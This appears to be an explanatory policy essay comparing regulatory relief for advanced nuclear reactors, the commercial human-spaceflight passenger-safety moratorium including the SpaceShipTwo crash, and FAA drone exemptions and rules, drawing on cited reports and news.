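In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress cut the hourly fees that advanced-reactor applicants pay for reviews and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to develop licensing guidance for microreactors that covers staffing, emergency planning and security. It set faster review schedules for some repeat designs at existing nuclear sites. It also ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy.

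In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One directed a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). It also set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor application.

The NRC published Part 53, the framework Congress had requested, on March 30, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that it arrived more than a year early. Companies can still use the older rules. Part 53 lets a designer use risk analysis to set safety and security requirements, and NEI Magazine reports that it removes the need for "numerous exemptions". NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half. The agency issued a second rule on the day it announced Part 53, which Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive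 Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes as streamlining environmental review.

Under Part 53, the kind of analysis NuScale used to justify exceptions becomes an ordinary way to comply. A respectable argument for this change is that an agency that keeps granting the same exemption probably has a bad rule. But confidence in such a change usually comes from seeing that the exemptions worked, and the NRC had no commercial SMR in operation to show whether they had.

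### Three reactors by July 4

In another of the May 2025 orders, Trump bypassed NRC licensing by telling the Department of Energy to approve private companies' test reactors under its own authority. Since 1975 the NRC has licensed commercial reactors, while the department has approved its own, mostly for research and weapons work. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes the order: the energy secretary "shall approve at least three reactors", with the goal of bringing all three by July 4, 2026 to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

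The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. Four American reactors made the date.

| Reactor | Company | Critical in 2026 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 4 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Reactor Pilot Program |
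| Groves | Oklo | August | Reactor Pilot Program |

The Department of Energy (2026) declared the goal met with Unity, which ran under a successor to the pilot program. If only reactors in the pilot program itself count, the third was Aalo-X, which the Department of Energy (2026) says went critical early on the Saturday of the deadline.

The Energy Department was responsible for the safety review of all of these projects. Michigan Public (2025) described the NRC as "only consulting", though the NRC lent the department about a dozen experts to work with some 30 of its own. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" whose members worked to speed its application and reported directly to the energy secretary. For these projects, the Energy Department both promotes and inspects reactors, as a single agency did before 1975.

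The department also changed the standards that its reviewers applied. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of its rewritten safety orders and found that they were over 750 pages shorter than the originals, about a third of the former length. Among the changes:

- Operators no longer have to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA, so long as they stay under the legal limit.
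- Companies no longer have to assign an engineer to each critical safety system.
- Seven security directives with over 500 pages became one order of 23 pages.
- The old ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers became advice that companies "should" avoid them.

The experts who reviewed the text for Brumfiel agreed that the changes loosened the standards. Page counts alone are weak evidence of this, since a long rule can be a bad one. The department had given the new orders to the companies but not to the public, and released them only after Brumfiel's report. Michigan Public (2026) later reported on the effects for groundwater and the environment. The department also exempted the new reactors from environmental reviews.

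The department described the first run of each of the four reactors as a "zero-power" test. Such a test confirms that the fuel sustains a chain reaction as the designers calculated, but the core produces almost no heat. The test therefore cannot show whether the cooling works, how the fuel holds up after a year, or what happens when a hot reactor loses its pumps, and the exemptions for small reactors depend on the answers to those questions. Valar soon ran its reactor at higher power. NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) put the output at tens of kilowatts of heat by late June, whereas one of X-energy's reactors would produce 200,000 kilowatts.

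### Was regulation holding the industry back?

The pilot program is probably the best evidence for the developers' view that it was. It offered a faster route to approval, but Michael Goff, an Energy Department official, told company executives in June 2025 that it was "not a funding opportunity". Companies with their own investors joined, and four reactors were running about a year later. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, said research reactors normally take at least two years from the start of construction.

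Nick Touran is chief nuclear officer at Ocean Atomics, which is not in the program. He told NPR he was excited that, after 40 years of talk, companies were finally building small reactors and looking for a market. American companies had indeed built almost no new reactor types for decades.

Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of town-owned utilities, planned to build six NuScale reactors at Idaho National Laboratory with a combined output of 462 megawatts. In January 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The estimated price of the power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies of about $30 per megawatt-hour. The group and NuScale blamed the increase mainly on steel prices and interest rates. Utilities had signed up for only about a quarter of the output, and the two partners cancelled the project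 in November 2023.

By then NuScale had its main exemptions. The company says its first application cost more than $500 million to prepare, a huge sum for a startup but only about an eighth of the $4 billion increase in the plant's estimated cost. Regulation may have raised the cost in other ways. The project was to use a 77-megawatt version of the reactor that the NRC did not approve until May 2025, and years of waiting expose a project to inflation. Safety rules also add steel, concrete and staff. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told Brumfiel that dropping ALARA could mean less shielding and longer shifts, which would make plants cheaper. Even so, the customers left because of the price of the power, and no pending exemption would have brought it back to $58.

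Oklo, a California company, applied in 2020 to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which components safety depended on, but it left the company free to apply again. The NRC had asked for the missing information repeatedly, so the denial seems to have resulted more from Oklo's failure to do the analysis than from the agency's inability to cope with a new design.

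Oklo then went to the Energy Department. Its Groves reactor in Texas went from groundbreaking to criticality in less than a year. Patel (2026), in *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, identifies it as the first of those five reactors on private land. The department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Groves is a test reactor for isotope production and training, and Oklo plans to use it to prepare for the Aurora, which the company has yet to build.

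The NRC now reviews reactor applications much faster. In September 2026 it gave the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, a permit to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports a 14-month review, four months shorter than planned. In November the agency approved construction of four X-energy reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas after an 18-month review. This was its third advanced-reactor construction permit of the year. Neither plant may load fuel without a separate operating license.

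Dow has its permit but has not decided whether to build. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, with startup in the early 2030s if it goes ahead. Edward Stones, a Dow executive, said the company would weigh "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability", none of which is a licensing problem.

In Canada, Ontario Power Generation has approval for the reactor model that TVA has chosen and is already building it at Darlington. In November 2026, the utility announced that the first unit would miss its October 2030 target and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget. *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule* (Keefer, 2026) quotes the utility as explaining that the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, was still finishing the engineering for a "first-of-a-kind" reactor.

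Approval was probably the main constraint on small test reactors. For power plants, the main constraints so far appear to be cost and unfinished engineering. Investors have put billions of dollars into the pilot companies, which fits the prediction that regulatory relief attracts investment. But much of that money comes from Silicon Valley, where demand for electricity to run AI data centers was growing anyway.

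### Test data and deadlines

Former regulators and independent engineers raise different objections. Huff objects mainly to the secrecy. She thinks ALARA deserves another look, because regulators have often applied it beyond what is reasonable. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump fired in 2025, doubts that shorter orders save time, since the detailed ones told contractors how to comply. Campbell worries that a company following the looser discharge rules could break the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

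The strongest criticism comes from Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry. He called the July 4 race "essentially an exercise in public relations" and said that working test reactors should not be confused with plants that can produce electricity safely and steadily. The Energy Department says that the requirements it cut were unnecessary and that safety has not suffered, but a few months of low-power operation are not enough to show who is right.

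NuScale asked the NRC to drop particular requirements and gave a reason for each, in some cases supported by an experiment. If the cooling tests had failed, NuScale could not have justified omitting safety-grade backup power. The Energy Department loosened its orders for a whole group of dissimilar reactors because the president wanted three of them running by a certain day, not because of any test result. Brumfiel found that officials had begun removing ALARA from the orders by August 2025, months before the energy secretary approved ending it.

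A deadline doesn't always replace evidence. The NRC must answer within 18 months but can still refuse, whereas the pilot order set the number of reactors the secretary had to approve. The department was also more careful in some ways than the order required. It held Groves at a final checkpoint for about three months after criticality before clearing it to run without restrictions.

The pilot reactors could still supply evidence for later decisions. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies use data from Energy Department and military test reactors in applications for commercial reactors, though the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial plant itself. Supporters of early relief recommend this sequence. It works only if the test reactors run hot enough and long enough to answer the open questions, and if someone records what goes wrong. The Energy Department's new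 orders, however, reduce record-keeping requirements and raise the radiation dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation begins.

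## The ban on passenger-safety rules for commercial spaceflight

In 2004, before any American company had flown a paying passenger to space, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. Congress wanted companies to build an operating record first, so that the FAA could learn from it before regulating. Small-reactor developers, by contrast, have asked regulators to accept analysis in place of such a record. Congress set the spaceflight moratorium, often called the "learning period", to last eight years, but it has now lasted almost 22.

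### What Congress barred

Under the *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, the FAA could restrict a spacecraft's design features or operating practices to protect the people aboard only after that feature or practice had killed or seriously injured someone on a commercial flight, or had contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of doing so. Each rule had to describe the incident behind it. From December 23, 2012, the FAA would be free to propose rules without waiting for an incident.

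Companies had complained to Congress about slow and costly launch licensing. The House Committee on Science worried in its report *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* (2004) that excessive regulation would stifle the industry. The House had passed an earlier version of the bill by 402 to 1, but the final vote was 269 to 110, according to SpaceRef's *Commercial Space Bill Wins Final Approval*.

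The requirement to wait for an incident alarmed opponents most. James Oberstar, a Minnesota Democrat, objected that he did not want to see "people dead from a space experiment" before the government stepped in, Space Daily reported. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the science committee, replied that the industry was still "the preserve of visionaries and daredevils and adventurers" who would fly at their own risk. Boehlert (2004) also pointed out in a letter to colleagues that the final bill gave the FAA more authority than the version nearly everyone had supported.

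### Consent in place of rules

Passengers instead sign a form, but the company must first tell them in writing about the risks and the safety record of that type of vehicle. Before taking their money, it must also tell them that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The warnings must mention known and unknown hazards and the possibility of injury or death, according to SpaceNews.

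A space tourist who gives informed consent takes the risk and gets the benefit, so the objection that early exemptions put the risk on other people does not apply. Tickets cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and nobody needs to make the trip.

A passenger can consent only to risks that somebody has identified, and a new vehicle may have almost no safety record. The science committee tried to reduce this problem by asking for the record of every vehicle of the same type, including government ones, but that helps little when the design is unlike anything that has flown.

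Congress also did not expect lawsuits to substitute for the missing safety rules. Witnesses at a 2003 hearing broadly agreed that early customers would have to waive all claims against the companies that flew them. The 2004 Act required passengers to waive claims against the federal government.

### People on the ground

The moratorium never covered rules that protect bystanders. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, a company seeking a license must show that it can fly without endangering people and property not involved in the flight. The FAA can therefore require crew training and a way to put out a cabin fire, because a disabled pilot could crash into a town. These rules also make the people aboard safer, though their legal purpose is to protect the public.

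Companies must also insure against harm to bystanders, covering the largest loss that the FAA considers reasonably likely, up to $500 million. The government can pay for damage beyond the insured amount, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress appropriates the money. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation noted in *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015) that nobody had yet used this indemnity, which dates from 1988.

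In November 2026, the FAA proposed changes to its launch rules on aborting a rocket's flight and on the treatment of reentry risks, and a wider licensing overhaul is due in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*).

### The loss of SpaceShipTwo

On October 31, 2014, a rocket-powered craft called SpaceShipTwo broke apart during a test flight near Mojave, California. Scaled Composites had developed it for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell seats. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was badly hurt. No passengers were aboard.

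SpaceShipTwo had a "feather", a tail assembly that pivots upward to slow and steady the craft on its way down. Alsbury unlocked the feather too early, near the speed of sound. The force of the air then pushed it open and tore the craft apart.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, put the main blame on Scaled rather than Alsbury. It found that the probable cause was the company's failure to consider, and protect against, the chance that one human error could destroy the vehicle. Alsbury was working under time pressure, with vibration and loads he had not recently experienced. According to Smithsonian Magazine, people on the program understood that early unlocking could be catastrophic, but the craft had no warning system to prevent it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Virgin Galactic crash* reported board member Robert Sumwalt's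 complaint that Scaled had "put all their eggs in the basket of the pilots doing it correctly".

The FAA had a chance to catch the problem when Scaled applied to fly SpaceShipTwo under an experimental permit, a quicker form of approval that the 2004 Act created for test flights without paying customers. Applicants had to analyze the hazards from software and human error. According to an NTSB press release carried by SpaceRef, the FAA granted Scaled a permit and renewed it once before noticing that its analysis did not meet this requirement. The agency then waived the requirement because Scaled's application described other precautions, but it did not make sure that Scaled was taking them.

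The FAA justified its 2013 waiver by saying that the flights would not endanger the public, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia. The NTSB found, in an executive summary also on SpaceRef, that the agency had not understood whether the precautions would protect against a single catastrophic error and had not determined whether the remaining precautions were enough to keep the public safe. SpaceNews reported that the NTSB also criticized the FAA for rushing the permit. The 2004 Act gave the agency 120 days to decide on an application and required it to notify Congress whenever it missed the deadline.

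The moratorium does not explain the crash by itself, because the FAA already had a rule that required the missing analysis and chose to waive it. But the agency could defend the waiver by considering only the safety of people on the ground. If it had also had a duty to protect the crew, it would have had a harder time ignoring pilot error.

The crash also shows a limit of informed consent. Scaled had not treated pilot error as a possible cause of the feather opening, so a passenger's consent form could hardly have included a useful estimate of that risk.

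NTSB chairman Christopher Hart said new protections on the craft would prevent a repeat of the accident. The board called for better guidance on human error and recommended that the FAA build a database of lessons from commercial space mishaps. The death also permitted a new safety rule under the 2004 Act, but only one aimed at the feature or practice that had failed. Waiting for an accident before writing each rule is a slow way to address human error, because the errors can differ from one cockpit to the next.

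The House voted for a long extension of the moratorium in May 2015, two months before the NTSB announced its findings. The extension became law in November, four months after the findings.

### Eight end dates

The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* gives the original reason for the moratorium, and the Senate committee's 2015 report gives the reasons for the next two dates. The later dates come from the amendment history on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law.

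| Year of law | FAA may propose rules from | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | December 23, 2012 | Let a new industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens |
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 | Rules could slow innovation while it was unclear what the FAA should regulate |
| 2015 | October 1, 2023 | The industry was still maturing |
| 2023 | January 1, 2024 | None in the amendment |
| 2023 | March 9, 2024 | None in the amendment |
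| 2024 | May 11, 2024 | None in the amendment |
| 2024 | January 1, 2025 | None in the amendment |
| 2024 | January 1, 2028 | None in the amendment |

In 2015 the Senate committee thought that "objective metrics" might be better than a fixed date for deciding when the industry was mature enough to regulate, and its bill ordered the government to propose some. The committee also wanted a five-year extension of the ban, while a House committee started with an end date of 2023 and then voted for 2025. The *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015) set the end date at 2023.

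Unlike several renewals of the nuclear liability cap, the five spaceflight amendments of 2023 and 2024 changed only the date.

### The flights that did not happen

In 2004, eight years probably seemed long enough for companies to build an operating record. At the 2003 hearing, Phil McAlister of the consulting firm Futron presented a forecast that suborbital flights, which reach space but do not go into orbit, could carry more than 15,000 passengers a year by 2021. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jeff Greason of XCOR, another rocket company, both expected to fly paying passengers within three to five years.

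The GAO counted 11 American commercial space operations with people aboard in 2021, including orbital ones. If each had been a separate flight with six passengers, the total would have been 66 people, less than half of 1% of the forecast. There were 38 operations from 2018 through 2023, with a peak of 12 in 2023.

Blue Origin, which has carried more passengers than the other suborbital operator, had taken a total of 98 people to space on its New Shepard rocket by January 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Space Tourism in 2026* (2026). At the rate forecast for 2021, the industry would have carried that many people every two and a half days.

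The safety record so far is good but short. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* found that, as of May 2025, no passenger, government astronaut or bystander had died in a commercial human spaceflight. Alsbury was the only crew member killed. By the rule of three, 38 flights without a death are too few to rule out a death rate of about 8% per flight, and that calculation assumes that very different vehicles carry the same risk.

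To show that fewer than one flight in 1,000 kills anyone, the FAA would need 3,000 flights without a death. The industry would have flown that many in about 14 months at the forecast rate, assuming six passengers per flight, but would need 250 years at the 2023 rate.

Passenger-safety rules cannot have caused the shortfall, since there were hardly any. Other regulation may have contributed, and the industry might have grown even more slowly without the moratorium. But its present troubles have other causes. Virgin Galactic flew its last passengers in June 2024 and retired its only working spaceship. *Virgin Galactic Moves Forward on Delta Class Suborbital Flights* (David, 2026) reports that the company blames the latest delay to its new spaceship on the time needed to integrate and test avionics software. Demand for seats at $750,000 has been strong, but the company has warned of substantial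 doubt that it can stay in business, according to Jspace News' *Virgin Galactic moves first commercial flight to early Q2 2027* (2026). Blue Origin stopped its tourist flights to concentrate on the Moon.

### RAND's advice and the industry's reply

The 2015 law required an independent review of whether the industry was ready for safety rules, and the FAA hired RAND to do it. RAND's report was *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, by Ligor, Miller and colleagues. According to the 2023 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, RAND recommended letting the moratorium expire while companies continued to develop voluntary standards. Companies and standards organizations had made some progress on the standards, but the consensus was that "significant work remains to be done".

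The industry replied that the voluntary standards should come first, which is reasonable in some ways. A winged craft released from an airplane and a capsule on top of a rocket need different rules, and the engineers who build them know more than the FAA about how they fail. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation.

The Senate committee had endorsed this sequence in 2015, but eight years later the standards were still unfinished. If the moratorium lasts until companies finish their standards, companies that dislike regulation have a reason to delay them. RAND's proposal avoids this problem by letting both kinds of work proceed at the same time.

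If the moratorium expired, the FAA would regain the power to propose passenger-safety rules, but none would take effect until it had written them and heard objections. The agency had already set up a committee in April 2023 to get the industry's advice on what the rules should contain. Congress extended the moratorium anyway, as critics of temporary relief would predict.

### A date or a number of flights

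The moratorium was meant to let the FAA learn from flights carrying people, but it ends on a set date regardless of how many have flown. If flights are rare, the FAA will have little evidence by then, and companies can truthfully argue, at that deadline and the next, that it is too soon to regulate.

Congress could instead end the moratorium after a set number of flights, but the fewer flights the industry made, the longer its exemption would last. At the 2023 rate, the industry would need more than 40 years to reach a threshold of 500 flights, and passengers would have no federal safety rules in the meantime.

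A better design would end the moratorium at a flight count or a fixed date, whichever came first, and would not require statistical proof of danger before the FAA could write rules. The agency could base rules on engineering analysis, as nuclear regulators do, and on near misses, which accumulate faster than deaths. The 2004 Act already allows rules based on near misses, and the database the NTSB recommended would help the agency find them.

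Suborbital tourism will produce little new evidence before January 1, 2028. Virgin Galactic does not expect to fly customers until the second quarter of 2027, in a new class of spaceship that had not begun flight tests when it moved to New Mexico in October 2026. Blue Origin's pause in suborbital flights, announced in January 2026, will last at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Jeff Bezos Space Ride Prices Resurface at $200,000-Plus* (2026).

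## Drone exemptions under the 2012 aviation act

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress treated commercial drones and model aircraft differently. Section 333 let the FAA exempt commercial drones from aviation rules, case by case, if it found that they could fly safely. Section 336 barred the agency from writing any new rules for model aircraft. Commercial and hobby users often flew the same machines, so the following years allow an unusually direct comparison of conditional exemptions with a ban on rulemaking.

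### Two kinds of relief in one law

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that wanted to fly one in 2012 faced rules meant for airplanes with people aboard. Among other things, it needed an airworthiness certificate, the FAA's confirmation that an aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA's *N 8900.313*, a notice to its inspectors, describes commercial drone flights as prohibited without authorization.

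The text of both sections is in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112–95* (2012).

| | Section 333 | Section 336 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Commercial operators | People flying for hobby or recreation |
| What it offered | Permission to fly without an airworthiness certificate | Freedom from any new FAA rule |
| Finding of safety | Required, based on the drone's size, weight, speed and place of use | None |
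| Who set the conditions | The FAA, which could change them | Congress |
| End date | None, but meant to fill the gap until the FAA wrote general rules | None |

To qualify under section 336, hobbyists had to keep the aircraft in sight, give way to crewed aircraft, warn any airport within five miles and follow the safety guidelines of a national hobby organization. The FAA could still penalize anyone who endangered other aircraft. The FAA (2014) published an interpretation of the section because so many people asked what it covered.

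Section 336 restricted the regulator more than the spaceflight moratorium did, because it had no end date and no exception for accidents. It made some sense for model-airplane clubs, whose members had flown for decades under their own safety codes, but it applied equally to new camera-drone owners who had never joined a club.

Whether an operator needed an exemption depended on the purpose of the flight, which has little to do with its risk. A real estate agent needed an exemption and, under its usual terms, a pilot's license to photograph a house from a drone, but a neighbor could take the same picture for fun without either.

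### More than 5,500 exemptions

Congress gave the government 180 days to decide which drones could fly without waiting for general rules. The FAA granted its first exemptions in September 2014, more than two years after that deadline. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) covers the period after those exemptions.

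Early applications took as long as 215 days. In 2015 the FAA began using a template for requests that closely resembled ones it had already approved, and hired contractors to check them. It granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. By the summer of 2016 the total had passed 5,500.

A typical exemption allowed flights by day, below 400 feet, within the operator's sight and away from people and airports. The operator had to hold a pilot's license, maintain the drone and report on its flights every month. The drone had to stay at least five nautical miles from any airport with a control tower unless the operator had a formal agreement.

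The contractors checked whether an application was complete, but nobody checked whether the applicant understood the conditions or could meet them. When police found one operator flying a mile from a major airport, he told the FAA that he had not read and understood his exemption, and he received a warning letter.

The operators' monthly reports listed the aircraft, the location and any incidents, and could have started an operating record. But they went to the FAA's air traffic division, which did not routinely analyze them or share them with the division responsible for inspections. One operator's reports showed four months of night flights, in breach of its exemption. An inspector found out only after a complaint prompted a request for the reports.

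The inspectors also had little idea where to find operators. The address the FAA had for an exemption holder was often that of the lawyer who filed the application, and one operator flew in 12 places across six states in a month. The inspectors' database for drone incidents also included training sessions and meetings, and its entries followed no standard format.

By April 2016 the agency had opened 30 enforcement cases against drone operators of all kinds, collected $22,805 in penalties, and sent at least 625 educational letters.

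The FAA regarded these flights as low-risk, which was reasonable for a light drone flown by day in an empty field. The inspector general objected that the agency did not yet know the full range of risks, including what a small drone would do to a jet engine. The FAA accepted all six audit recommendations and promised to share its drone data with field offices by November 2017.

### How much Part 107 owed to the exemptions

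In June 2016 the FAA issued Part 107, its general rule for drones under 55 pounds. Most commercial operators no longer needed an exemption, and a knowledge test replaced the pilot's license. The rule kept many of the standard exemption's other conditions, including that drones fly in daytime and within the operator's sight.

The exemptions seem to have played only a limited part in shaping the FAA's general rule. Congress had ordered such a rule in 2012, on a timetable that pointed to August 2014. The agency published its proposal in February 2015, when it had granted only a small fraction of the 5,500 exemptions, and it still had no routine way to analyze the monthly reports when it issued the final rule.

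What the FAA probably did learn was what operators wanted, because thousands of companies asked for nearly the same permission.

Part 107 did not allow flights at night or beyond the operator's sight, but operators could apply for waivers. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *New Audit Announcements* describes both uses as highly valued by industry. In 2021, the FAA amended the rule to allow some flights at night and over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. The GAO's list of conditions for night flight includes up-to-date training or testing for the pilot and anti-collision lights visible for three miles.

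Night flying best supports the view that waivers lead to rules. An agency can let selected operators fly at night, see whether lights and training are enough, and then let everyone fly at night on the same terms.

### Hobby drones under the ban on rules

Drone sales were growing quickly, and the FAA forecast sales of 1.9 million in 2016. Reports of drones near other aircraft or in places they should not have been rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015, most of them from pilots. The inspector general's staff analyzed 1,411 reports from November 2014 to January 2016. The drone was at or above 400 feet in 71% of the reports and within 500 feet of an aircraft in 21%. A pilot took evasive action or declared a near miss in 4%, or about 56 cases.

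These figures are weak evidence that the risk per flight was rising. The FAA had not verified the reports, nobody knew how many drone flights there had been, and pilots may have started looking harder for drones. Usually nobody could tell whether the operator was a hobbyist or a company, which was the reason for the FAA's next step.

In December 2015 the agency required owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register them, hobbyists included. It received more than 500,000 registrations within a year. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement for model aircraft. The court held that it was a new rule about model aircraft, which section 336 prohibited.

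Congress restored registration that December and repealed section 336 in October 2018. The replacement law still exempts hobbyists from Part 107, but it requires them to pass a safety test and to get permission before flying in controlled airspace, such as the area around a busy airport.

The ban lasted less than seven years, whereas Congress has kept extending the spaceflight moratorium. One likely reason is that airline pilots and their passengers, unlike space tourists, had not agreed to take the risk, and the pilots were the ones filing the reports.

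### Collisions and crashes

The GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the NTSB opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and October 2024. The NTSB attributed five of the incidents to a midair collision between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

Five collisions is a small number for a fleet that the FAA expected to include more than a million commercial drones and about 1.87 million recreational ones by the end of 2025. But the collision rate depends on how many hours those drones fly. If they averaged 10 hours in the air a year, they would fly about 29 million hours in total. If they averaged 50, they would fly about 144 million, and the same number of collisions would mean a rate one-fifth as high. The NTSB also investigates only some incidents, so the count may miss minor collisions.

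One of the best-documented collisions happened in September 2017, four months after the *Taylor* ruling. A hobbyist near New York City flew a small drone about two and a half miles away, well beyond where he could see it, and it hit an Army helicopter. The helicopter landed safely with a damaged rotor blade. The NTSB blamed the hobbyist for deliberately flying the drone out of sight and noted that he did not fully know the rules. Section 336 did not protect his flight because he could not see the drone, but it had stopped the FAA from requiring hobbyists to take a test that might have taught him the rules.

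In January 2025 another drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put the plane out of service for several days. The drone's pilot had also lost sight of it.

In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, but a crash rate can't be calculated without a count of Amazon's flights.

### Deliveries and pilot programs

Part 107 does not let a company carry other people's goods for pay beyond the operator's sight, and the FAA cannot waive that limit. A delivery company must therefore qualify as a small airline and then get exemptions from airline rules that make no sense for a drone, such as the requirement to carry certain documents on board.

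The successor to section 333 authorizes these exemptions and expires in 2033. The White House science adviser has cited drone waivers as a precedent for AI.

The government also set up programs to test harder kinds of flight. The Integration Pilot Program ran from 2017 through 2020, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The FAA followed it with BEYOND, whose first phase ended in 2025 after identifying further challenges (Daleo, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, 2026). A second phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reports that this phase will add up to eight participants. The FAA announced the second phase seven weeks after sending its final rule on flights beyond the operator's sight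 to the White House for review.

### The proposed rule for flights beyond sight

A drone is far more useful if it can fly out of its operator's sight, for example to inspect 50 miles of power line, but the operator then cannot see a helicopter approaching it. By December 2025 the FAA had granted more than 1,000 waivers for these flights to applicants who explained how they would detect and avoid other aircraft.

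Most systems that help drones avoid other aircraft rely on ADS-B, in which an aircraft broadcasts its position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up the signal, and the operator or the drone's software steers away. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters might not carry a transmitter. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect them, with varying success. Regulations generally prohibit drones from broadcasting on ADS-B because so many of them could overload the frequency.

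The FAA asked for public comment on drone flights beyond the operator's sight in *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations* (2023), and in 2024 Congress set a deadline for a rule. The agency published its proposal, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025. It would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds fly as high as 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). Companies with small, lower-risk operations would need only a permit, which the FAA says it could issue promptly. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry-agreed standards instead of obtaining the usual airworthiness certificate.

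The most disputed part of the proposed Part 108 rule is who must give way. A drone yields to every other aircraft under Part 107, but the proposal would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position to yield to the drone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions for aircraft that are using airports, in the busiest controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas.

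Pilots object that they cannot avoid drones they cannot see. *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from the NAAA, the association of crop-dusting pilots, argues that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect every aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. The FAA plans to define a cheap portable beacon that any pilot could carry, but no manufacturer has built the beacon specified in an earlier FAA standard, partly because of the cost.

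Furchtgott-Roth (2025), in a comment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replies that the critics ignore how many such flights already take place without "a rash of accidents". She adds that crewed aircraft must generally stay at least 500 feet from people and structures, so a 400-foot ceiling for drones leaves a 100-foot buffer. But pilots and other aviation groups told the GAO that helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, so the buffer may not exist for them.

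Her argument about the baseline is stronger. Crop-dusting planes had 60 accidents in 2024, 13 of them fatal. If a drone sprays the field instead, it can crash without killing a pilot.

The record under waivers is also a poor match for the proposal. Operations under most waivers test whether a drone can avoid aircraft that broadcast their positions, but the dispute is about aircraft that don't. These waivers cover drones under 55 pounds, while the proposal would allow drones 24 times as heavy, which would hit with 24 times the energy at the same speed. Some heavier drones have flown under separate exemptions.

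As of December 8, 2026, the FAA had not issued a final Part 108 rule. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the draft since July 10. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA published the proposal nearly 11 months late and then missed the legal deadline of December 7 for the final rule.

### Whether the exemptions were worth the wait

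More than 14 years after the 2012 act, operators still depend on case-by-case relief to fly drones beyond their sight, so the complaint that such relief took a decade is fair for those flights. It is less fair for ordinary commercial flights, which had a general rule 21 months after the first exemptions. A DRONELIFE article calls the early system "clunky" but adds that "it got us started".

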